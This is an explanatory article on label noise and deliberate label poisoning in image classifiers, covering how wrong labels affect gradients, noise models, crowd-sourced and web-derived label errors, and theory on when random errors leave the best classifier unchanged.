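# Label noise and label poisoning in supervised image classification

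## How an image classifier learns from labels

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as assigning a handwritten digit to one of ten numerals or a photograph of a skin lesion to one of several diagnoses. Image classifiers are usually built by supervised learning, in which people collect images, label each one with its class, and run an algorithm that adjusts a neural network until its outputs agree with the labels. Which images the finished classifier treats as cats therefore depends on which training images were labelled "cat". In most datasets some labels are wrong, because annotators misread pictures and labelling programs make mistakes. Somebody with access to the labels could also change them on purpose. Some wrong labels do almost no harm and others do a great deal, depending on how they affect the network during training.

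### From pixels to a gradient step

A computer stores a colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels high and 32 wide, as an array of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one brightness value per pixel for each of red, green and blue. A neural network passes this array through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The penultimate (second-to-last) layer outputs a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises the image. In ResNet-50, a standard network, this list has 2,048 numbers. Images that the network treats as alike have similar feature vectors.

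The final layer turns the feature vector h into one score per class. The score for class j is oⱼ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ, where wⱼ is a list of weights belonging to that class and bⱼ a constant. Scores can be any size and can be negative, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(oⱼ) / Σₖ exp(oₖ)

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, in that order, and the scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

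Training first uses the label y to compute the loss, a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the label. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gave to the labelled class. If the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "truck" 0.1, the loss is −log 0.7, about 0.36, when the label is "cat" and −log 0.1, about 2.30, when it is "truck".

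Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss over all n training images small. That average is the empirical risk:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) stands for the probabilities that the network computes for image xᵢ. The label yᵢ appears only as the second argument of the loss. The formula has no term for who supplied the label or how sure they were, and a wrong label has the same 1/n weight as a correct one.

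To reduce the risk, the algorithm needs the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss changes as each number in the network changes. Putting the softmax into the loss gives L = log Σₖ exp(oₖ) − o_y. The slope of the first term with respect to oⱼ is the softmax probability pⱼ, and the second term contributes −1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the label is written as a vector y with a 1 in the labelled position and 0 elsewhere, the gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, the prediction minus the label. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through the derivation and explains why networks aren't trained on accuracy directly. Accuracy changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero wherever it is defined and can't be used to determine which way to adjust the network.

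Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to carry this gradient back from the scores to every weight in the network. The algorithm moves each weight a small step against its gradient. In practice, it averages the gradient over a small batch of images before each step and goes through the whole training set many times.

### One wrong label against many right ones

With the right label, the cat photograph produces the gradient (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A step against it raises the cat score and lowers the other two. If somebody has labelled the same photograph "truck", the gradient is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) − (0, 0, 1) = (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), and the step lowers the cat score and raises the truck score. The wrong label's gradient is about three times as long as the right label's (1.16 against 0.37). Subtracting the whole gradient from the scores would raise the probability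 of "cat" from 0.70 to 0.79 with the right label and lower it to 0.46 with the wrong one. Real training takes far smaller steps and applies them to the weights.

The imbalance grows as the network becomes more certain. At probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the network's output almost matches the right label, so the gradient for that label has a length of only about 0.02. The gradient for the label "truck" has a length of 1.39, which is nearly sixty times as large.

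A few wrong labels usually don't ruin a classifier, because training adds together the gradients from many images. Suppose ten cat photographs all get the prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and nine are labelled correctly while one is labelled "truck". Their gradients sum to (−2.0, 2.0, 0.0). The cat entry is negative, so gradient descent still raises the cat score. With only two right labels for each wrong one, the sum is (0.1, 0.6, −0.7), and the cat score falls. If the network cannot distinguish such images, training settles where the predicted probabilities equal the label frequencies. *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a blurry photograph that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt, where a prediction of exactly (0.6, 0.4) minimizes the expected loss. By the same reasoning, the prediction for the ten cats ends at (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the classifier labels them all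 "cat".

The effect of wrong labels depends on how many of them agree and which images they are attached to. In the final layer, the gradient on wⱼ is (pⱼ − yⱼ)h, a multiple of the image's feature vector h. A step of size η on one image therefore changes the class-j score of a second image, with features h′, by −η(pⱼ − yⱼ)(h·h′) through those weights, and images with similar features are affected most. For example, a training set might contain 5,000 photographs of cats, 500 of them labelled "truck". If the wrong labels are spread evenly, correct labels outnumber them nine to one among cats of every sort. If all 500 fall on black cats, and the set has only 600 black cats, most black cats are labelled "truck", and a network that can distinguish black cats from others will learn to classify them as trucks. A network flexible enough to separate one image from all its neighbours can even fit a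 single wrong label, which is called memorisation.

### Features learned beforehand

Few people now start from random weights. They adapt a network already trained on a large collection of other images (pretraining). In fine-tuning, they continue training all or most of its weights on the new labels. With a frozen encoder, they leave the pretrained network unchanged, use it only to turn images into feature vectors, and train just a final layer, often called a linear probe, on the new labels. The gradient from a wrong label can alter the features themselves in fine-tuning, but only the final layer when the encoder is frozen. For 1,000 features and ten classes, that layer has 10,000 weights and ten constants, compared with about 25 million weights in a ResNet-50.

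Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, compared both routes on 24 classes of retired data-centre hardware, plus a "none" class for everything else. The training labels came from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Five fine-tuned networks reached between 63.5% and 65.0% accuracy on test images labelled by people. A linear probe on frozen features from DINOv2, an encoder pretrained without labels, reached 64.0%. Lobandi and colleagues take the narrow spread as a hint that errors in the training labels, rather than the choice of network, limited accuracy. Consistent with this, the model that made the labels scored 66.2% on the same test, and none of the networks trained on its labels beat it. Ambiguous test images cannot fully explain the limit, since the best trained network still misclassified about a quarter of the 782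 images on which two annotators agreed. But all the networks also had the same shortage of examples for rare classes, so these results only suggest that label noise limited accuracy.

### Training, validation and test sets

A network can fit its training images, including any wrong labels, without getting better at classifying new images, so low training loss is little evidence of how well it will classify them. Researchers therefore divide a dataset into three parts. They compute gradients only on the training set, and use the validation set to choose between models and settings, such as when to stop training. At the end, they use the test set to measure accuracy, the fraction of images on which the classifier's answer matches the label.

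That measurement depends on the accuracy of the test labels, and errors shared by the training and test labels can make a classifier seem more accurate than it is. Lobandi and colleagues put near-duplicates of test images back into the training set. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points when scored against labels from the vision-language model, but by less than 0.1 points when scored against human labels. The network had learned to repeat the duplicate's label, and scoring against the model's labels counted this as correct whether or not the label was right.

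Four datasets recur throughout research on wrong labels:

- MNIST holds 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cats, dogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but spreads them over 100 classes, 600 to a class.
- ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted under nearly 22,000 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English.

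According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people who say a model was "trained on ImageNet" usually mean ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class subset fixed for a 2012 competition. The organisers withheld its test labels, and most papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images.

### Where labels come from and who can change them

ImageNet's labels came from crowd workers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the classes, collected candidate photographs for each from Flickr and other search engines, and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, filter the results. Each image got one label. Each image's proposed class came from the search query, before any person looked at the picture. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel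 and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators go through the validation set again. They found about 12% of the labels incorrect and objects from more than one class in a third of the images, and they attribute many of the arbitrary label choices to the query. They make no claim about the training set. They also note that taking the majority answer from several workers reduces random slips but leaves any mistake that most workers share.

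Some images need experts to label them, and experts also disagree. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes wrong and inconsistent labels in medical imaging to differences in doctors' experience and judgement. Trained labellers disagree even about hardware parts. When trained engineering students labelled the test images for Lobandi and colleagues, two of them chose the same class only 74% of the time. One student shown the same image again about 200 tasks later repeated the earlier answer 84% of the time.

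Taking labels from existing text costs less than paying people to write them. A caption, a shop category or the search term that found an image can serve as its label without anyone checking it. TinyImages, a 2008 collection of 80 million small pictures, was labelled this way, and Russakovsky and colleagues judged it poorly suited to evaluating algorithms because of its many errors. CIFAR-10 uses images from TinyImages, but students were paid to label them afresh. Hospitals have richer text in radiologists' reports on each scan. For CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, a program searched those reports for mentions of each finding and turned them into labels. Ma and colleagues use CheXpert as one of their examples of real clinical label noise.

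Labels increasingly come from another model. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL list every object in photographs from two standard collections. They estimate that this can cost as little as a thousandth of human labelling. The labels reached 50% to 80% of human quality, yet classifiers trained on them performed about 90% as well as those trained on human labels. The model did well on people, cars and guitars but badly on ambiguous names such as "mask", "tape" and "marker". Its errors also depended on the wording of the request. It wrongly added objects that often appear together, such as a bus in a street scene, when given the full list of classes, and it missed objects that were hard to see when asked about one class at a time. On the collection with more common objects, a two-stage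 procedure that drew up a short list and then checked each entry brought the trained classifier to 82.7 on a standard 100-point score, compared with 83.3 with human labels.

In the hardware dataset, a model also labelled over 300,000 training photographs. Its labels matched the human ones on 77.9% of the test images people had assigned to a hardware class. On images people had marked "none", it named a part four times in five. The test set deliberately includes extra disputed images, so the training labels are probably better than these figures suggest. A common compromise is to have people check the difficult cases. In *Human-Corrected Labels Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a person correct only the images on which vision-language models disagree. This saves labour but misses errors on which the models agree.

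Each of these routes gives different people a chance to change a label:

| Source of the label | Who could change it |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | A worker, or the contractor who merges the answers |
| Experts | An expert, or whoever administers the records |
| Web text | The author of the caption or listing, or the owner of the site |
| Written reports | The author of the report, or the programmer who maintains the extraction rules |
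| Another model | Whoever supplies the model or writes its instructions, or the author of any text it reads beside the image |

The label source in the last row is the newest. Lobandi and colleagues let a model browse shop pages for photographs. They treat its output as untrusted and discard any image address that did not appear on a page it had fetched. A listing that misnames its part would pass that check, but the damage would be limited in their case because a model later labels each photograph from the image and uses the listing's category only when it cannot decide. Labels from any source end up in a file, usually as plain integers. Anyone who can write to that file, on a company server or a public download site, can change a label without changing an image.

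### Noise and poisoning

Ma and colleagues define label noise as a discrepancy between the observed label and the true class. Neither this definition nor the empirical risk depends on intent. A label flip, which replaces one training image's label with another class, yields the same gradient whether it was made by accident or on purpose. Intent still matters a great deal for judging risk and choosing a defence, and it separates label noise from label poisoning. Label noise consists of wrong labels that nobody chose in order to cause harm. It includes labels from a crowd worker who clicks at random to finish sooner and a seller who misnames a part to attract buyers, since neither is trying to affect a classifier. Label poisoning is the deliberate change of training labels to alter the trained classifier, with the images left untouched. Noise occurs where images are hard to classify, class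 names are vague or workers are careless, whereas a poisoner can choose which images to relabel and which class to give them, so that their gradients push the classifier in the same direction.

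## Kinds of label error

The noise rate of a dataset is the fraction of its training labels that are wrong. Datasets with the same noise rate can have different patterns of error. At a noise rate of 20%, mislabelled images of cats might be spread over every other class, or they might all be labelled "dog", in which case their gradient updates all raise the score for "dog". Researchers describe the pattern with a transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of true class i is labelled j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal entry Tᵢᵢ is the probability that an image of class i is labelled correctly. If class i makes up a share sᵢ of the images, the expected noise rate is Σᵢ sᵢ(1 − Tᵢᵢ).

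### Symmetric and pair noise

Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over all the wrong classes. With C classes and a noise rate of η, every diagonal entry is 1 − η and every other entry is η/(C − 1). For three classes and a noise rate of 30%, the matrix is:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
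| Truck | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Pair noise sends the errors from one class to one particular other class. In this example, cats and dogs exchange 30% of their labels and trucks keep theirs:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under pair noise, 30% of cats carry the label "dog", twice as many as under symmetric noise. But if the three classes are equally large, the noise rate of the whole dataset is only 20%, because every truck label is right. Published experiments also state rates that are higher than the noise rate of the whole dataset. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) uses the standard recipe for CIFAR-10, which relabels trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and exchanges cats and dogs, each with a probability of 0.4. The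 recipe relabels images in only five of the ten classes, so "40%" noise makes 20% of all labels wrong.

Symmetric noise rates can also mislead, because researchers follow two conventions. After picking an image to corrupt, some draw its new label from the C − 1 wrong classes, and others draw it from all C classes. Drawing from all C classes leaves the true label unchanged one time in C. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the resulting noise rate as (C − 1)p/C, where p is the probability of picking an image. With p = 0.5, only 45% of the labels end up wrong for ten classes. For 100 classes the figure is 49.5%, so the choice of convention makes little difference.

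*A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the two conventions "symm-inc" and "symm-exc", according to whether the random draw includes or excludes the true class. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, exclude it so that the quoted figure equals the actual noise rate for any number of classes, while the paper on data ambiguation includes it. The conventions differ most in the hardest tests. At a nominal 80% noise over ten classes, 28% of the labels are still correct under symm-inc and 20% under symm-exc. Some papers leave the choice unclear. Ma and colleagues describe a draw from all classes but give the formula for a draw from the wrong ones, so "50%" on their nine-class tissue dataset could mean that 44% or 50% of the labels are wrong.

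### Errors that depend on the image

Under image-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the individual image as well as its class. A blurred photo of a kitten, for example, is easier to mistake for a dog than a sharp photo of a cat, but a single matrix gives both the same error probabilities. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, use a matrix T(x) that varies with the image x. Its entry Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that image x, with true class i, gets the label j. Ordinary datasets have only one label per image, which is too little to estimate these probabilities, so researchers who want image-dependent noise at a known rate simulate it.

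Xia and colleagues multiply the pixel values by a table of random numbers, one table for each true class, and use the results as scores for the wrong classes. The errors do depend on the image, but arbitrarily. A cat might be likely to become a "truck" only because of the random numbers. Ma and colleagues object that such errors may not resemble those of human experts, and in LNMBench, their 2025 benchmark for label noise in medical images, they let a trained model's confusions choose the wrong label:

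1. They train a classifier on the dataset's test set, whose labels they treat as clean.
2. For each training image, they draw a flip rate q from a bell curve centred on the intended noise rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and cut off at 0 and 1.
3. They run the classifier on the image, remove the score of the true class and apply the softmax to the remaining scores.
4. They keep the correct label with probability 1 − q. Otherwise, they draw a wrong class using the probabilities from step 3.

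Suppose the classifier gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "truck". Excluding "cat" and rescaling the other two gives 2/3 for "dog" and 1/3 for "truck". If q is 0.36, the photograph keeps its label with probability 0.64, is relabeled "dog" with probability 0.24 and is relabeled "truck" with probability 0.12. If the classifier gave "truck" a far lower probability than "dog", a wrong label would almost always be "dog".

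This procedure chooses realistic wrong labels, but it draws the flip rate q at random, independently of the image, so a clear photograph is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one. The wrong labels also reflect a network's confusions, which may differ from a doctor's. LNMBench therefore includes three datasets with real clinical errors alongside the simulated ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses a network's confusions, but averages them over each class. All photographs of benign moles then have the same chance of being labeled "melanoma", so this noise is only class-dependent.

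### How crowd workers mislabelled CIFAR

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images, so that they could compare real errors with simulated ones. They counted any answer that differed from the official label as wrong.

Three workers labelled each of the 50,000 images for CIFAR-10N, the new set of CIFAR-10 labels. Workers earned three cents for each ten-image task, which had a two-minute limit, and a bonus if they completed more tasks than average. Wei and colleagues blocked people who answered in obvious patterns, such as choosing the same class every time, but did not use the official labels to reject anyone's work. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image. Choosing among 100 classes had taken five to six minutes per image in a trial, so workers first picked one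 of 20 broad groups and then a class within it, with an example picture of each class.

| Labels | How they arise | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, random | One worker's answer | 17.2% to 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | Majority of three answers, or a random one if all differ | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | A wrong answer wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N, fine | One worker's choice of class | 40.2% |
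| CIFAR-100N, coarse | The same worker's choice of broad group | 25.6% |

Majority voting halved the noise rate, but it can't correct an image that all three workers mislabeled in the same way. All three agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images and were all correct on 59.79%, which leaves about 240 images with a unanimous wrong label. The noise rate also depended on who did the work, which neither T nor T(x) takes into account. Wei and colleagues had split the images into ten batches at random, so the batches should have been about equally hard, yet the noise rate for a single worker's answers ranged from 13% in one batch to 28% in another. They suspect that more careless workers happened to take the noisier batch.

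Most classes lost many labels to one or a few similar classes and a few labels to all the others, roughly a mixture of pair and symmetric noise. Confusion between two classes was often more common in one direction, with workers labeling trucks "automobile" and deer "horse" more often than the reverse. In CIFAR-100N, nearly two-thirds of the errors put the image in the wrong broad group of similar classes. Simulated class-to-class noise for CIFAR-100 usually keeps every error within the correct group, so it leaves out these errors.

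Wei and colleagues then tested whether the errors depended on the image. They used a network trained on the official labels to turn the CIFAR-10 images into feature vectors, and divided each class into five clusters of similar images. If errors depended only on class, deer in every cluster would be mislabelled "horse" at about the same rate, but the rates differed visibly between clusters. When they simulated class-dependent noise with the same overall matrix as the human labels, the rates looked alike across clusters. A statistical test on the distances between human and simulated error rates gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. This value is too small, because they repeated the clustering ten times on the same labels and counted the repeats as separate evidence.

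Nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes showed the dependence at the 5% level, with "automobile" the exception, but only about 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes did. Wei and colleagues conclude that human errors may depend on class alone for some classes. Low statistical power is another possible explanation, since CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, or about 100 per cluster, with one new label per image.

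Errors also appear to do more harm when they depend on the image. Ordinary training on the official CIFAR-10 labels reached 92.9% accuracy. Training on one set of single-worker labels reached 85.0%, while training on simulated labels with the same transition matrix reached 91.0%. Because the matrix was the same, the six-point difference must come from which images were mislabeled. For CIFAR-100, the difference was only 1.2 points.

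### Wrong images from web search

Some label errors come from web searches that return the wrong images for a label, rather than from crowd workers who choose the wrong label for an image. Jiang and colleagues, at Google, built datasets with known rates of this kind of search error. They started from Mini-ImageNet, a set of small images from 100 ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car. For each class they ran image searches, using the class name or an existing training image as the query, and asked three to five people per result whether the label was correct. They collected about 800,000 answers on 212,588 images and found 54,400 wrong images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the original training images, in ten steps, with wrong images found for the same class, keeping the labels unchanged.

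Unlike with symmetric noise, the mislabeled images tend to look like correctly labeled ones, the errors depend on the individual image, and the true class is often missing from the dataset's list. The 2020 survey calls errors of this last kind open-set noise. The transition matrix T can't represent them because it has no row for a class outside the list.

When Jiang and colleagues trained networks from scratch, web errors reduced accuracy less than symmetric noise did. Averaged over the ten noise levels, the best accuracy during training was 64.9% with web errors and 58.3% with symmetric noise on Mini-ImageNet, and 77.7% and 53.8% on Stanford Cars. With a pretrained network, the difference disappeared on Mini-ImageNet (81.6% with web errors and 82.3% with symmetric noise) but remained on Stanford Cars. Web errors were also harder to counter. At 50% noise on Mini-ImageNet, their own training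 method improved on ordinary training by 16.3 points when the noise was symmetric, but by only 2.4 points when it came from web errors.

The two studies simulated noise differently, which may explain why real errors did more harm than simulated ones in the CIFAR results but less harm here. Wei and colleagues gave their simulated noise the same class confusions as the human labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric noise, which can put the label of a sports car on a picture of a van. Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images are still related to their labels. Web errors may also do less harm when a picture belongs to no class on the list, because training on it doesn't lead the network to confuse two listed classes. Real errors are therefore of several kinds, and a result for one kind of simulated noise may not apply to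 either crowd or web labels.

### When a label is hard to call wrong

All these noise rates assume that each image has one true class, but some images fit more than one. In several CIFAR-100 photographs, a man holds up a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but many workers chose "man", which Wei and colleagues had to count as an error. Workers used "man" more than 750 times, although only 500 training images officially belong to that class. Part of the 40.2% noise rate therefore comes from labels that correctly describe the image, but Wei and colleagues do not estimate how much.

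The number of images found to have several valid labels depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Four earlier efforts found them in 11.0% to 21.6% of ImageNet's validation set. Volkov and colleagues found them in a third, which they attribute to their instruction to label everything from the start. Other images have no valid label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the ImageNet classes, reports that about 5% of the images show nothing from the 1,000-class list. The only remedies are to remove the image or to add a class, such as "none" in the data-centre hardware dataset.

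A blurred image may not show which species an animal belongs to, even though it belongs to only one. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how much people disagree on such images. They collected 511,400 judgments on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and released them as CIFAR-10H. People agreed almost unanimously on some images but split between classes such as cat and dog on others. The workers had no time limit, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed too many easy check images. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 5% of individual answers in CIFAR-10H are wrong, compared with about 18% in CIFAR-10N. The two sets of images are similar, so much of the noise in CIFAR-10N probably comes from hurried or careless work rather than blurred images.

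Medical specialists may disagree even when they work carefully. In *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists marked visual signs of a common skin cancer on 204 images. Three of them nearly agreed with one another on 74% to 78% of the images, but with the fourth on only 47% to 52%. This consistent gap suggests a different standard more than random mistakes. Doctors often settle doubtful cases by examining tissue under a microscope, but even then agreement is only moderate in dermatology, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025). People who check medical datasets therefore need a rule for borderline cases. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (2023) told its annotators to report a label error only if they thought the label was wrong, not if the case was merely ambiguous.

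### One true label or a distribution

The case for one true label is that many of these questions have an answer, whether or not the annotators know it. The blurred animal was a cat or a dog, and a vote of 30 to 21 doesn't make it partly both. On this view, disagreement is a measurement problem. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces the approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 proposed estimating the hidden true labels and each annotator's reliability together. Their procedure guesses the true labels, estimates from them how often each annotator errs, weights the annotators accordingly, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The noise rate and the transition matrix also have meaning only if each image has a single true class. Votes can also be a poor guide to real ambiguity, since the contrast between CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-10H suggests that pay and time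 limits alter them.

Those who prefer a distribution answer that a classifier has only the image as input, so when the image is ambiguous, the best prediction divides the probability among the plausible classes. A single label instead trains the network to put all the probability on one class. Peterson and colleagues propose using the shares of the votes as the training target, so the vector y in the gradient p − y holds those shares instead of a single 1. For the vote of 30 "cat" to 21 "dog", y is (0.59, 0.41, 0), and a network that predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) gets the gradient (0.11, −0.21, 0.10). A gradient descent step then raises the dog score and slightly lowers the cat score, whereas the majority label "cat" would have done the opposite.

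Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on CIFAR-10H, once with the vote shares and once with single labels. Vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which served as the test set, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar photographs, such as zebras that had to count as horses. The networks' confidence improved more than their accuracy. On the less similar photographs, cross-entropy loss fell from 2.9 to 1.8, and the networks' confidence in wrong answers was much lower. The gains in accuracy are modest for 51 judgments per image, since the same total number of judgments could have labelled half a million images once each. In a large dataset with many similar blurred animals, single labels would also provide some of the benefit of vote shares, because training would bring the networks' predictions close to the label frequencies.

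The stronger argument for keeping the votes comes from medicine, where datasets are small and false certainty is harmful. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* points out that a majority vote records a diagnosis backed by two of three doctors the same way as a unanimous one. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) makes a similar point about bone-marrow cells on which two blood specialists disagree: the final label doesn't show that the cell was borderline, and a model trained on one specialist's labels learns that specialist's standard. But the distribution of votes also depends on who voted, and a panel with more people like the fourth dermatologist would have produced different shares.

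Neither view fits every disagreement, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not classify label variation as signal or noise in advance. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a statistical model that separates item difficulty, annotator bias and momentary slips. The model also helps to judge whether one shared truth or individual truths fit a task better. They tested it on sentences, not images, and it needs several labels per item from identifiable annotators. Most image datasets store only one label per image, so nobody can separate these causes in them without collecting new labels.

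## When random errors leave the best classifier unchanged

A classifier can learn the right classes from a training set in which most labels are wrong. Take ten classes with symmetric noise at a rate of 60%. A photograph of a cat still has a 40% chance of carrying the label "cat", against 6.7% for each of the nine wrong labels, so a network that learns to predict the most likely label will answer "cat". The general argument that random errors are harmless rests on five premises:

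1. Errors ignore the image, so every image of a class has the same chance of each wrong label.
2. Errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, at the same rate for every class.
3. The right label stays more common than any single wrong one.
4. There is enough data to show which label is most common for each sort of image.
5. The learner finds the best predictor of the noisy label.

Real datasets break some of these premises, and the damage depends on which ones and by how much.

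### The majority argument

Some images are ambiguous, so the argument has to work with probabilities. Let tₖ be the probability that an image with given pixels belongs to class k, and qₖ the probability that its recorded label is k. The most accurate classifier possible, known as the Bayes classifier, picks the class with the largest tₖ. Under symmetric noise at rate e over K classes, an image can get the label k in two ways. Either k is its true class and the label survived, with probability (1 − e)tₖ, or it belongs to another class and the error landed on k, with probability (1 − tₖ)e/(K − 1). Adding the two gives

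qₖ = e/(K − 1) + (1 − eK/(K − 1)) tₖ

This is the same straight line for every class. Its slope is positive as long as e is below (K − 1)/K, so the class with the largest tₖ also has the largest qₖ. For ten classes at 60% noise, the line is qₖ = 0.067 + 0.333tₖ. An image that is 55% cat and 45% dog gets the label "cat" 25% of the time and "dog" 21.7% of the time, so the lead for "cat" shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3.3. At 90% noise, the slope is zero and the labels carry no information. Above 90%, the most likely class becomes the least common label. The threshold is 50% for two classes and 99.9% for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k.

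These random errors preserve the ranking of the classes but not their probabilities. A network that predicts the noisy labels perfectly gives an unmistakable cat a 40% probability of being a cat, so its confidence is too low, although its answer is correct. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) formally defines noise tolerance in a way that doesn't require correct probabilities. The classifier that minimises the average loss on noisy labels only has to be as accurate on true labels as the one that minimises it on clean labels.

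In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) turned the ranking argument into a theorem about consistent learners, whose estimated label probabilities approach the real ones as the training set grows. They proved that such learners approach the accuracy of the Bayes classifier at any symmetric noise rate below (K − 1)/K. They cite earlier proofs that some neural networks are consistent when suitably built and trained. Their own networks, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, lost accuracy very slowly until the noise rate neared 90%, the limit for ten classes, although nothing in the training enforced consistency.

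Experiments had already come near the limit five years earlier. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept every correct label and added randomly labelled images to the training set:

| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Share of all labels that are wrong | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 90% | 85% |
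| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 99.9% | 70% (right class among the top five) |

These results are real, but the experimental conditions were favorable. The number of right labels never fell, whereas in a dataset of fixed size each wrong label replaces a right one. Rolnick and colleagues also chose the best of four learning rates (step sizes) separately for each noise level.

With only two classes, a much smaller share of the labels can be wrong before the best classifier changes. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, trained a network to separate real faces from forged ones on about 933,000 images, and flipped the labels of a growing share of both kinds. Accuracy started at 0.96 and fell by 0.04 with about 25% of the labels flipped and by only 0.07 with 37.5% flipped. At 50%, where in theory the labels are worthless, the network classified every face as real.

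Cao and Gong suspect that the model answered "real" because the training set had slightly more real faces. But flipping half the labels in each class leaves equal numbers of "real" and "fake" labels, so the labels would no longer reflect that imbalance. Another possible cause is how they chose the final model. They kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, and the validation set also had slightly more real faces, so a model that always answered "real" would score higher than one that always answered "fake".

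### Uneven errors

Suppose annotators label 20% of cats "dog" but get every dog right. An image with a 55% chance of being a cat and a 45% chance of being a dog is then labeled "cat" 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.55) and "dog" 56% of the time, so the best predictor of the label answers "dog". Clear cats are still classified as cats, since 80% of them keep their label. The answer changes only for images with between a 50% and 62.5% chance of being a cat, because 0.8 × 0.625 is one half. If annotators also label 20% of dogs "cat", the ambiguous image is labeled "cat" 53% of the time, and the best predictor answers "cat" again. With two classes, the difference between the two error rates moves the boundary. Crowd workers' errors in CIFAR-10N were often uneven in this way.

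Priebe and colleagues quote a 1992 result by Lugosi on the cost. For two classes with flip rates α and β, both below one half, a consistent learner ends up with the error rate of the Bayes classifier multiplied by

1 + 2|α − β| / (1 − 2 max(α, β))

For rates of 0.2 and 0, the factor is 1.67. They write this as the limit that the error rate approaches, but the cat example suggests that it is a worst case. If every image were just under 62.5% cat, the Bayes classifier would misclassify 37.5% of them and the one trained on noisy labels would misclassify 62.5%, which is 1.67 times as many. If every image were clearly a cat or clearly a dog, neither classifier would make any errors.

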